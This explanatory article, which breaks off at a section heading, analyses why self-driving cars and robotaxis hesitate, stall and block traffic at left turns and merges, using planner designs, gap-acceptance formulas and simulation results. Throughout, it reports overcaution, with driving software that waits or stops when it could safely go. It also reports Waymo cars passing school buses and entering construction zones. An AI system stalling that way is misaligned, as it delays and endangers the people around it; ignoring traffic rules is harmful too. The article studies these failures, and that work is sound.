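# Excessive caution in self-driving cars at intersections and merges: why they hesitate, stall and block traffic, and what can be done

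## How a self-driving car decides to go, and how it gets stuck

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver. It is excessively cautious when it could safely go but waits, and the wait delays or endangers other people. This happens at left turns, at the ends of on-ramps, at four-way stops and behind trucks that block the lane. The wait usually lasts a few seconds, but occasionally the car does not move again on its own and traffic backs up behind it. The problem is most visible in robotaxis, which carry paying passengers within a set area, because nobody is in the driver's seat to press the accelerator.

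Several thousand robotaxis now operate on American roads. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each of the two November 2026 recalls by Alphabet's Waymo covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the company's whole fleet. A June recall covered 3,871, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, but it included only cars with the fifth-generation driving system, so comparing the two figures may overstate the fleet's growth. Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis on the Texas state register by December 4, 2026, though the register counts all cars allowed to run without a driver, whether or not they are carrying passengers. Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go already had 400 cars running without staff on board in Wuhan in August 2024, and Pony.ai and WeRide also run services.

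Waymo completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week, so even a rare failure can happen every day. If one ride in 10,000 ended with the car stuck in a traffic lane (a hypothetical rate), Waymo cars would block lanes 50 times a week.

### One left turn, step by step

When a robotaxi turns left at a green light without a green arrow, oncoming traffic isn't stopped for it. This is called an unprotected left turn. The law requires the robotaxi to yield to oncoming cars, so it needs a gap, meaning the time between two successive vehicles in the stream it has to cross. A merge is much the same problem, except that the car joins the stream instead of crossing it and must also match its speed.

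The software first works out what is around the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one component combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a set of identified objects, such as an oncoming van or a person near the crosswalk. Another component predicts how those road users will behave and generates trajectories for the car, each consisting of a path and the timing of the car's movement along it. A separate layer then verifies the trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

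The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, compares several options. The planner in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposes several kinds of behavior, such as going straight or changing lanes, works out the best trajectory for each, and picks the one with the highest utility, a single score for how good the outcome would be. The planner in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) discards any trajectory that leaves the mapped road or breaks a limit on speed, acceleration, curvature or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), then scores the remaining candidates, which average about 15 per scene.

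The simplest version of the final choice comes from *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021). Its planner estimates a probability of collision, p_col, for each candidate trajectory τ, and keeps only the candidates for which

p_col(τ) < p_max

where p_max is a limit that the engineers set. Among those it takes the trajectory that covers the most distance. If no candidate passes, it takes the one least likely to collide. Then it repeats the whole procedure a moment later.

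Suppose p_max is 1 percent and the robotaxi at the green light has three candidates. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule just given.

| Candidate | Distance covered | Chance of collision, clear view | Chance of collision, truck hides the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn now | 20 m | 0.4% | 3% |
| Creep forward | 2 m | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Wait | 0 m | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With a clear view, all three options pass, and the car turns because turning covers the most distance. With the truck in the way, turning fails, so the car creeps as far as it safely can and then waits. The oncoming lane may have been empty the whole time. The two columns differ only in how much information the software had about the lane, and that difference caused the delay. The steps also don't count the seconds already spent waiting, so if the view stays the same, the planner will produce the same result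 after a minute as it did at the start.

### Why waiting passes the checks

A planner mostly checks for mistakes that a car makes while moving. *LookOut* (2021) lists penalties for overlapping another road user's predicted position, driving fast close to others, following too closely, straying from the lane, running a red light, speeding, and accelerating or braking harshly. A car standing at the stop line incurs almost none of these. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, the traffic-law terms are meant to make the car follow the rules "when in motion", which suggests that they rarely penalize a stationary car.

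*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) shows how a car can get stuck while obeying almost all of its rules. Its method ranks driving rules by priority and, when the car cannot obey them all, relaxes the least important first. The researchers put a parked vehicle in the car's path. The method relaxed the lowest-ranked rule, which sets a minimum speed, and the car stopped behind the parked vehicle. This satisfied every other rule, but a parked vehicle may stay for hours, and the car could wait behind it for just as long. The method found an alternative only after the researchers also relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort, and that alternative slightly violated the lane-keeping rule.

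Some planners build the stop into their guarantee of safety. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) deals with road users whom the sensors cannot detect because something blocks the view. At each step, its planner looks for a "hopeful" plan that would still leave the car a safe way out at the next step, wherever others could have moved by then within the traffic rules. If it finds such a plan, the car acts on it. If not, the car carries out the fallback prepared one step earlier. The car therefore always has a safe trajectory, provided that it starts out safe and that the planner either calculates exactly where others could be or overestimates it. Overestimating causes delay because it rules out openings that were really there.

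*Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (2017) describes a simulated vehicle that chose a new trajectory every half second and always had a safe braking maneuver in reserve. When the vehicle approached an obstacle with an opening large enough to drive through, its safety check was too conservative to find the opening, so it braked.

Engineers can counter hesitation by rewarding progress, but the planner weighs that reward against safety and comfort. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* weights collision at 100, clearance from other road users at 10, and progress and comfort at 1 each. Assuming for simplicity that all four are scored from 0 to 1, a 1 percent chance of hitting another vehicle would count against a plan as much as making no progress at all.

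None of the four terms measures the queue behind the car. These are research planners, and the weights in a commercial robotaxi may be quite different. Waymo also runs a program called the Critic, which reviews driving logs for undesirable behavior, including how smoothly the car moves through a turn. A company that measures hesitation this way can train its software to hesitate less.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" neural networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands instead of working through separate steps, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that such systems alone did not meet its safety bar. End-to-end networks don't have to contain an explicit list of candidates to reject, but they still seem to hesitate. When Tesla's Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026,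 The Verge's reviewer found the ride smooth but the driving hesitant.

### Hesitation, standoff and stall

A car hesitates when it waits a few seconds even though it could safely go. The robotaxi at the green light passes up two gaps that the driver behind it would have taken, then turns in the third. How long it waits depends heavily on its critical gap, the shortest gap that its planner will accept.

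In a standoff, two or more road users each wait for another to move. Suppose a robotaxi and a minivan reach a four-way stop at the same time. The minivan's driver waves the robotaxi through, but the robotaxi's planner keeps it stopped until the minivan's path is clear, so neither moves.

A stall is a stop in a traffic lane or intersection that the car does not end on its own within a normal time. For example, a robotaxi might stop behind a delivery truck on a narrow street and still be there ten minutes later with its hazard lights flashing. A hesitation or a standoff can turn into a stall if nothing ends it.

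Remote assistance is often supposed to get a stuck car moving again. Staff at a distance answer the car's queries or suggest a path, but they do not steer. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as information or advice, and excludes both driving and urgent safety intervention. AVSC (2023), an industry group that writes best practices for automated driving, uses the term "triggers" for certain conditions under which a car can request this help. Remote assistance works as long as somebody answers promptly, and getting a prompt answer was the difficulty during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

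If the car cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. (Some UN drafts now use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead, as in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026).) *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) uses the definition from the engineering society SAE, which gives the purpose as reducing the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not complete its trip. The paper notes that this definition sets no criteria for which stopped state is acceptable in a given situation. A car stopped in a quiet parking space would meet the definition, but on some readings so would a car stopped in the middle of a busy street.

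### A test for excessive caution

Many robotaxis stop for reasons other than caution. A car with a flat battery cannot move, and a car that has just been in a crash should stay where it is. A software fault can also stop a car whose planner would otherwise have moved it forward. From the sidewalk, these stops look the same as a cautious car's stall behind a delivery truck, so the two kinds are hard to count separately.

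Sometimes stopping is correct, and two recalls of Waymo cars addressed too little caution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that might be impassable. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Most of the later school-bus violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several had driven into active construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. The same fleet can therefore wait too long at one intersection and go too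 soon at another, and making its cars bolder everywhere would make the second problem worse.

A wait is excessive if a competent human driver would have gone safely in the same situation and the waiting added delay or danger for others.

Regulators have been moving toward both halves of this test. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft global regulation requiring automated cars to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). By May, its drafters were revising guidance on "unreasonable disruption of traffic" (listed by GlobalAutoRegs). The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their cars perform on the road (UN News, 2026). Any serious count of bad stops would need such records.

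The flooded lane fails the first question because a careful driver would also have stopped, however long the queue. A robotaxi that hesitates at an empty intersection fails the second because it delays only its passenger. Waiting ten minutes behind the delivery truck is excessive if the oncoming lane was clear and a careful driver would have pulled around, but not if the only way past was over a crowded sidewalk.

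The comparison is with a careful driver because many human drivers take gaps they should leave alone, and a robotaxi that doesn't take those gaps is not at fault. The outcome alone also doesn't show whether a decision was right. A driver who darts through a short gap without crashing has not shown that the gap was safe. A robotaxi that waited because a truck hid the oncoming lane may have been right to wait, even if the lane turned out to be empty.

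## Waiting for a gap: how the threshold sets the delay

Traffic engineers were calculating waits at unprotected turns long before there were self-driving cars, and the same arithmetic applies to a robotaxi. It uses the critical gap, which human drivers have as well as planners, and the follow-up time, which is the time between two queued cars that turn one behind the other in the same long gap. With a critical gap of 4 seconds and a follow-up time of 2 seconds, one car can turn in a gap of 5 seconds, and two can turn in a gap of 7.

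The *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference for these calculations, publishes default values for human drivers. Bentley's *Two-way stop-controlled intersections*, a help page for traffic-modeling software, lists the values from the 2000 and 2010 editions. For a main road with one lane in each direction they are:

| Movement | Critical gap | Follow-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn off the main road | 4.1 s | 2.2 s |
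| Right turn onto the main road | 6.2 s | 3.3 s |
| Straight across the main road | 6.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Left turn onto the main road | 7.1 s | 3.5 s |

The top row corresponds to the robotaxi's left turn, although the manual's figure is for intersections without traffic lights. The other movements start from a side road, where the driver must cross more traffic or speed up to match the traffic ahead.

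Human drivers can differ a lot from these defaults. In *Estimating HCM Default Parameters for Louisiana*, Rahman, Moomen and Junaed (2025) used video from 26 intersections with stop signs on the side road. They estimated critical gaps of 7.1 to 10.1 seconds for drivers leaving the side road, and follow-up times of about 6 seconds. They attributed these long values to conditions on quiet side roads, and found that turning drivers accepted shorter gaps where the main road was busier. A robotaxi that rejected a 7-second gap at one of these intersections would have behaved much like local drivers. In *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections*, Mertens, Ruof and colleagues (2024) give rules of thumb of about 6 seconds for crossing a main road and 4 for merging onto it. The merging figure is 2 seconds shorter than the manual's value for a right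 turn.

Nobody can observe a driver's critical gap directly. Troutbeck and Brilon explain in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory* that an observer knows only that it is longer than the longest gap the driver rejected and shorter than the one the driver took. If a driver rejects gaps of 3 and 3.5 seconds and then takes one of 5, the critical gap is between 3.5 and 5 seconds. Researchers have to estimate the average from many such ranges, and different methods give different answers.

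A planner can have a critical gap even if none is written in its code. If it rejects every trajectory whose chance of collision exceeds a set limit, its critical gap is the shortest gap that keeps the turn within that limit. Engineers who tighten the limit therefore lengthen the critical gap, perhaps without realizing it.

### How long one car waits

Suppose oncoming cars arrive at random, at an average rate of q per second, and the robotaxi turns in the first gap of at least T seconds. The chance that a gap lasts at least T seconds is then e^(−qT). The wait for the next car doesn't depend on how long ago the last one passed, so we can treat the robotaxi's arrival as the start of a new gap.

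On average the robotaxi turns down e^(qT) − 1 gaps before a long enough one comes along. (If one gap in five is long enough, it turns down four.) Each rejected gap costs as many seconds as it lasts. Rejected gaps are all shorter than T, and their average length works out at 1/q − T/(e^(qT) − 1). Multiplying the number of rejected gaps by their average length gives the mean wait:

W = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

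With 800 oncoming cars an hour, q is 0.222 per second and the average gap is 4.5 seconds. The table compares the manual's threshold for a left turn with two longer, illustrative ones.

| Critical gap | Share of gaps long enough | Gaps turned down, on average | Average length of a rejected gap | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 s | 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 s | 2.6 s |
| 7 s | 21% | 3.7 | 2.6 s | 9.8 s |
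| 9 s | 14% | 6.4 | 3.1 s | 19.8 s |

Raising the threshold from 4.1 to 9 seconds slightly more than doubles it but multiplies the mean wait by more than seven. A longer threshold makes acceptable gaps rarer, so the car rejects more gaps before it goes. The average rejected gap is also longer, because the car turns down some fairly long ones. The number of rejected gaps grows exponentially with the threshold, so each additional second adds more to the wait than the one before. Raising the threshold from 4.1 to 5.1 seconds adds 1.8 seconds to the mean wait, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 7.3.

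Heavier traffic widens the difference further. At 1,200 oncoming cars an hour, the three thresholds give mean waits of 4.7, 20.9 and 48.3 seconds. This is one reason software that seems normal on a quiet street can seem far too cautious on a busy one.

Some waits are also much longer than the average. At 800 cars an hour, a robotaxi with a 9-second threshold would reject 15 or more gaps in a row on about one turn in nine, and 15 rejected gaps take about 46 seconds on average. With a 4.1-second threshold, it would reject that many on about one turn in 2,200.

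The formula assumes that cars arrive at random, which produces many gaps of less than a second that real cars do not leave. Troutbeck and Brilon note that this hardly matters, because drivers reject such gaps anyway, but that the model becomes deficient at high flows. Better models assume that some cars travel in bunches. Traffic lights also create bunches, and they limit the time available for turning. If the oncoming queue takes up most of the green, a car that needs 20 seconds of random traffic to find a gap may have to wait for the next green.

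### What happens to the queue

For the drivers behind the robotaxi, the important figure is how many cars can turn in an hour. Suppose there is always a queue. One car turns in any gap of at least the critical gap, tc. A second follows if the gap is at least tc + tf, where tf is the follow-up time, a third if it is at least tc + 2tf, and so on. Adding up the chances of all these gives the average number of cars that turn per gap. Multiplying by v, the number of oncoming cars (and therefore gaps) per hour, gives the capacity formula in the *Highway Capacity Manual*:

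c = v · e^(−v·tc/3600) / (1 − e^(−v·tf/3600))

With 800 oncoming cars an hour and a follow-up time of 2.2 seconds, about 832 cars an hour can turn left if the critical gap is 4.1 seconds, but only about 437 can if it is 7 seconds. If 500 drivers an hour want to turn left, a critical gap of 4.1 seconds leaves plenty of room for them. At 7 seconds, the queue grows by about 63 cars an hour and may eventually spill out of the turn lane and block traffic going straight.

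Slow starts make this worse. If the follow-up time also rises, from 2.2 to 4 seconds, capacity falls from 437 to about 287.

These figures assume that every car in the queue is equally cautious, but on today's roads most have human drivers. The robotaxi's own wait stays the same, since it depends only on the oncoming traffic and the robotaxi's threshold. To estimate the effect on the queue, suppose that one car in ten, at random, has a critical gap of 7 seconds, that the rest have 4.1, and that all have the same follow-up time. Applying the same reasoning to each pair of successive cars gives a capacity of about 750 turns an hour, compared with about 790 from a simple weighted average of 832 and 437. The first few cautious cars reduce capacity disproportionately because every driver behind one of them also misses the gaps it turns down. This is partly offset because a robotaxi that enters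 at the start of a gap of 7 seconds or more leaves at least 4.8 seconds for the next car, which is enough for a human driver.

This agrees with the older theory. Troutbeck and Brilon cite several studies indicating that an intersection's capacity is lower when drivers differ from one another, but higher when individual drivers are inconsistent, meaning that they reject a gap and later accept a shorter one. In ordinary traffic the two effects nearly cancel out, and leaving both out of the calculation changes the predicted capacity by only a few percent.

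Robotaxis could upset that balance in both ways, because they add drivers with unusually long thresholds, and those thresholds may never fall as they wait. In Louisiana, Rahman and colleagues found that as the number of rejected gaps rose, the critical gap fell slightly for right turns but rose slightly for drivers going straight across. They warned that impatience among right-turning drivers might compromise safety. The simple planner described earlier doesn't account for how long it has waited, so its threshold never falls.

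Automating the oncoming cars would also affect the delay. If 800 cars an hour arrived evenly spaced, every gap would last 4.5 seconds. A car with a critical gap of 4.1 seconds would take the first one, while a car with a critical gap of 7 seconds would never turn.

### Why engineers set long thresholds

A car should only accept a gap it can see. At 50 km/h (about 30 mph), an oncoming car covers 14 meters every second, so the robotaxi has to see 57 meters of empty lane to be sure of a 4.1-second gap. A 7-second gap requires 97 meters and a 9-second gap requires 125. A parked truck, a bend or a car waiting to turn the other way can easily hide that much road.

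Mertens and colleagues encountered an extreme case of this in recorded traffic from an intersection in Aachen, Germany. The recording covered only 35 meters of the main road on each side, so a car traveling at the speed limit reached the intersection about 2.5 seconds after it came into view. Human drivers wait for gaps of 4 to 6 seconds. Software that always allowed for another car just out of view would never have found a long enough gap. The researchers solved this by extending the recorded tracks 6 seconds into the past. A robotaxi cannot do that for a car it hasn't seen yet, so it can only creep forward for a better view or accept less certainty.

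Even when the oncoming car is in plain sight, the software has to estimate its speed. When Mertens and colleagues trained their gap-acceptance model, they added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 meters per second to the speed of the car that had priority. A planner that allowed for twice that error would have to assume that a car apparently doing 50 km/h might be doing 64. To be sure of a 4.1-second gap, it would need one that looked 5.3 seconds long. At 800 cars an hour, this alone would raise the mean wait from 2.6 to 4.8 seconds.

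Passenger comfort raises the threshold further. Suppose the car has to travel 15 meters from a standstill to clear the oncoming lane. This takes about 3.5 seconds at a brisk acceleration of 2.5 meters per second squared, and about 4.5 seconds at a gentler 1.5. A planner that accelerates gently for comfort therefore needs about one more second of gap. Together with the allowance for speed errors, this would raise the threshold to about 6.6 seconds and the mean wait to 8.3 seconds, more than three times the original wait. Neither allowance is unreasonable. A safety envelope, with its own assumptions about what the oncoming driver might do, can raise the threshold still more.

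Companies are also more likely to be blamed for a crash than for a delay. If a robotaxi turns in a 4-second gap and another car hits it, the company has to explain why its software chose that gap, whereas a 20-second wait delays only a handful of drivers behind it and usually goes unreported. An engineer choosing between 5 and 7 seconds therefore has good reason to choose 7, even if 5 would be better for traffic as a whole.

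Waymo's early service in Arizona is the best-known example. In August 2018 the news site The Information reported that people in Chandler were getting fed up with Waymo's vans, and several said "I hate them." Many complained that the vans hesitated too long at an unprotected left turn near the company's local base. In Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018), the self-driving consultant Brad Templeton argued that the sensors were not to blame. Waymo's vans carried a steerable long-range lidar that could see 200 meters or more. With a clear view, that gives nearly 10 seconds' warning of a car approaching at 45 mph, which is enough even for the 9-second threshold above.

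Templeton thought the vans were too timid. Every company wanted to avoid an early crash, and the public had become much less tolerant after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March. He expected that companies would eventually have to make their cars less cautious, because timid cars would not get far in a city like Boston. He thought a bolder car would annoy fewer people but run a greater risk of a crash. He also pointed out that computers could in principle time an oncoming car far more precisely than people can, and so turn safely through gaps that look tiny to a human. He did not expect companies to do this soon, because it would frighten other drivers.

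The complaints show that the vans waited long enough to anger neighbors, but they don't include measurements of the gaps in traffic. We also can't tell from them whether bolder driving has to be more dangerous; the crash records of deployed fleets are better evidence for that. The complaints date from a time when Waymo rarely ran its vans without a safety driver, so they are weak evidence of how its cars turn left now.

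### A test that grades caution

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scale for judging whether a car is too cautious and applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They tested the system in simulation on 14 maneuvers, running each of 783 scenarios three times. In the turn and roundabout scenarios, the car met one other vehicle.

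The scale has five grades, and the table gives the boundaries for four of the measures. The "shared area" is the patch of road both vehicles need to use.

| Measure | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from one vehicle leaving the shared area to the other entering it | under 1 s | 1–1.5 s | 1.5–2 s | 2–5 s | 5 s or more |
| Closest distance to the shared area while the other vehicle is in it | under 0.5 m | 0.5–3 m | 3–8 m | 8–15 m | over 15 m |
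| Delay in starting after the car ahead moves off | under 0.3 s | 0.3–0.8 s | 0.8–2 s | 2–3.5 s | over 3.5 s |
| Time behind the car ahead at steady speed | under 0.5 s | 0.5–0.9 s | 0.9–2.2 s | 2.2–3 s | over 3 s |

Another measure is how close the two vehicles came to colliding, compared with how close they would have come if the car had braked at once or after a human-like delay of 1.5 seconds. If a run gets different grades on different measures, the most aggressive grade counts, so a car is labeled "ultra-conservative" only if it is very cautious on every measure.

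Some of the boundaries rest on studies of human driving, and others on the researchers' engineering judgment. The scale is strict in places, since Liu and colleagues grade anything from 2 to 5 seconds between two vehicles as conservative, while more than 2 seconds counts as a normal interaction in earlier research. The 5-second boundary is easier to defend because it matches the default limit in a widely used program for finding traffic conflicts.

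On unprotected left turns, Autoware was ultra-conservative in the phase before the turn in 66 percent of runs, but it still crashed in 7 of 273 runs (2.56 percent). In 221 of the 266 runs without a crash, at least 5 seconds separated the two vehicles. Part of this delay came from where Autoware stopped. When it began at least 10 meters from the shared area, it usually stopped 8.4 to 9 meters short of it. Covering that distance would take about 2.4 seconds at its normal turning speed of 3.6 meters per second, and longer from a standstill.

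This suggests that Autoware could not use a 4.1-second gap in a steady stream of traffic. If it entered the shared area 5 seconds after the last vehicle had left, the next vehicle would already have arrived. This is not a measurement of Autoware's critical gap, because there was no second oncoming car to close the gap.

In this test, Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the rest of the system the true state of surrounding objects, so usual explanations such as poor sensors, hidden traffic and errors in measuring speed can't account for the long waits. The waits must have come from how Autoware predicted the other vehicle's movement or planned and carried out its own.

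The crashes had a different cause from the waits. All seven happened in runs that began with the vehicles between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds from colliding. Autoware started braking immediately, but on average it didn't brake hard enough. Harder braking might have prevented some of these crashes, but making Autoware wait longer after an oncoming car had passed would not have prevented any.

This is even clearer in right turns. Autoware crashed in 36 of 111 runs (32 percent), yet in 70 of the other 75 it got the ultra-conservative grade for the time between the two vehicles. In every crash it was already slowing down when the run began, but it braked lightly at first and hard only at the end. In 34 of the 36 crashes it had stopped by the end of the run, but too late to stay out of the other vehicle's way.

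Autoware crashed in 8 of 120 runs (6.7 percent) when entering a roundabout, and it was ultra-conservative before entering in nearly half of the runs. In 27 of the runs without a crash, the vehicle already in the roundabout reached the shared area before the run ended. Autoware entered that area 4.5 to 6.1 seconds after the other vehicle had cleared it.

When following another car, Autoware moved off 1.9 to 2.9 seconds after the car ahead, with a median of 2.0 seconds across 120 runs. That is only a little slow, since Liu and colleagues cite gaps of 1.1 to 1.8 seconds between one human driver starting and the next in a queue at a traffic light. But Autoware stopped about 7.5 meters behind the car ahead, compared with about 1.4 meters for human drivers. If the car ahead were 5 meters long, Autoware would have to drive about 12.5 meters to reach the stop line, and a human only about 6.4. Its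 follow-up time in a queue would therefore probably be longer than a human's.

Once moving at a steady speed, Autoware stayed a median of 8.5 seconds behind the car ahead, while human drivers on highways average 1.42 seconds. A lane full of cars spaced 8.5 seconds apart would carry only about 420 cars an hour, though it would leave large gaps for anyone waiting to turn across it.

Autoware is a poor stand-in for a commercial robotaxi. In a separate simulation of whole trips, Liu and colleagues estimated that it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver, and they say Autoware may not perform as well as a system like Waymo's. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on a track. It passed all ten runs, stopping when a dummy car turned across its path or a dummy child stepped into the road, but the runs did not test how soon it would go again.

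In other systems, as in Autoware, long waits don't prove that a car drives safely. A company that compares only crashes or only delays could easily miss a problem with the other.

In the whole-trip simulation, Autoware also made a stop that no change of threshold would have prevented. While turning left on a green light, it stopped and blocked the traffic behind it. It was yielding to a car approaching a red light on the cross street, because its prediction software did not take traffic lights into account and predicted that the car would drive straight through the intersection.

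## Merging: why planning for the worst case leaves no room to enter

A robotaxi turning left can wait at the line for a suitable gap. On a freeway ramp, it has to find one while moving, before the ramp ends, and then fit between two vehicles. If it plans for the worst from both, it needs a much larger gap than busy traffic offers.

### From the ramp to the lane

The car accelerates along the ramp toward the speed of the traffic it is joining and looks for a nearby gap. It then checks the lead gap, between itself and the car that will be in front, and the lag gap, between itself and the car that will be behind. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) models a car that may enter the lane if both gaps are acceptable and then accelerates until it has caught up with the traffic. Otherwise it waits for another opportunity.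 A slow entry makes the drivers behind slow down too, and the slowdown spreads back along the lane before it dies out.

Once the car is partly over the lane line, it has to finish the merge, because the drivers around it have started to make room and won't expect it to retreat.

A drawback of matching the speed of traffic is that the car stays beside the same gap and has to speed up or slow down to reach another. Suppose traffic moves at 25 meters per second (56 mph) with a car every 45 meters, or 2,000 cars an hour in one lane. A robotaxi moving at 20 meters per second drops back 5 meters every second relative to traffic, so a new gap comes alongside every 9 seconds. If it has 300 meters of ramp beside the freeway, it has 15 seconds to merge and can consider two or three gaps.

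If none of them is good enough, the robotaxi slows down and may stop at the end of the ramp. This avoids a crash but makes the next attempt harder. Even with brisk acceleration of 3 meters per second squared, a car needs 8.3 seconds and 104 meters to get from a standstill to 25 meters per second. A car already in the lane covers 208 meters in that time. The robotaxi therefore needs 104 meters more empty road behind it, or about 4 seconds more gap, than it would have needed at traffic speed. The drivers following it down the ramp also have to stop, and then face the same problem.

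### The safe-distance rule

The best-known worst-case rule for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, working at Mobileye, a driver-assistance and self-driving technology company, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS also covers cutting in, right of way and hidden road users, but its core is a formula for how far one car should stay behind another.

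The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates during that moment. It then brakes, but more gently than the car in front. The distance is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
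|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 25 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration by the rear car in that time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Gentlest braking by the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

With these values, the rear car travels about 13 meters before it starts to brake and 88 meters while braking. The front car stops in 39 meters. The safe distance is the difference, about 62 meters.

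A merging robotaxi needs enough room to follow the vehicle ahead safely and for the vehicle behind to follow it safely. Including 5 meters for its own length, that takes 128 meters of clear road, or a gap of about 5 seconds. At 2,000 cars an hour, the average gap is 1.8 seconds, and if cars arrive at random, about 6 percent of gaps are long enough.

If only the braking assumption b_min changes, from 4 to 6 meters per second squared, and the traffic and sensors stay the same, the safe distance falls to about 32 meters and the necessary gap falls to 2.8 seconds. The share of gaps that are long enough rises to about 21 percent. If the robotaxi can consider three gaps before the ramp ends, its chance of finding a usable one rises from about one in six to one in two.

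Other assumptions matter just as much. Every row of the table uses the formula at 25 meters per second and changes the example only as the left-hand column describes.

| Assumption | Safe distance ahead | Safe distance behind | Gap needed | Share of gaps long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 62 m | 62 m | 5.1 s | 6% |
| Robotaxi and driver behind both brake at 6 m/s² or more | 32 m | 32 m | 2.8 s | 21% |
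| Only the robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 32 m | 62 m | 4.0 s | 11% |
| Driver behind takes 2.5 s to respond | 62 m | 165 m | 9.3 s | 0.6% |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a robotic car can usually respond faster and brake more effectively than a human driver, so different response times and braking rates can be assumed for it. This helps reduce the gap the car needs ahead, because the company knows its own car's brakes. The gap it needs behind depends on the following driver, who may be tired or looking at a phone. A response time of half a second is plausible for software but optimistic for a person.

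Even these percentages may be too high. Real traffic has fewer very short gaps than random arrivals would produce, so for the same average gap it also has fewer long ones, unless cars travel in bunches.

The formula also shows that a robotaxi needs a longer gap if it stops at the end of the ramp. Suppose it accelerates from rest at 3 meters per second squared, and the driver behind must be able to hold 25 meters per second without ever getting closer than the safe distance. That driver has to be about 176 meters back when the robotaxi sets off. Fewer than 2 percent of gaps are that long, and the average wait for one is about a minute and a half.

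### A comparison with real merges

*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares worst-case distances with gaps observed on US Highway 101 during a morning rush. In the first calculation, the self-driving car must stay safe even if the car ahead brakes to a stop while the driver behind accelerates for 2.5 seconds before noticing. The second calculation leaves out the acceleration.

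| Traffic speed | Observed merging gap | Gap needed in the worst case | Gap needed if only the car ahead acts badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 43 m | 94 m | 52 m |
| 25 mph | 36 m | 84 m | 46 m |
| 22 mph | 27 m | 76 m | 41 m |

Planning for the worst case requires two to three times as much room as people had, most of it for the driver behind. If all three vehicles travel at 25 mph, the formulas give about 9 meters in front of the merging car and 65 meters behind it.

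The 2.5-second reaction time is pessimistic because it comes from a road-design guideline meant to cover 95 percent of drivers. But the milder calculation also requires more room than the observed gaps provided, so the problem remains even if the driver behind doesn't speed up. Shetty and colleagues concluded that worst-case planning was infeasible for merging. They recommended that vehicles exchange messages to agree on who goes first, though they acknowledged that this would be expensive and create security risks.

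Shetty and colleagues found a similar problem at left turns where a queue of vehicles hides the oncoming lane. Even if oncoming drivers react in 0.7 seconds, a self-driving car can guarantee a safe turn only if those drivers are going no faster than 17 mph. The researchers then allowed the car a small risk of collision, based on the San Francisco intersection with the most crashes of this kind. Because the car didn't know how busy the hidden lane was, it had to watch for 443 seconds without seeing an oncoming vehicle before it could turn. This figure is probably much too high for an established robotaxi service, whose cars use the same intersection every day and would already have given it a good idea of the traffic.

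### Who chooses the assumptions

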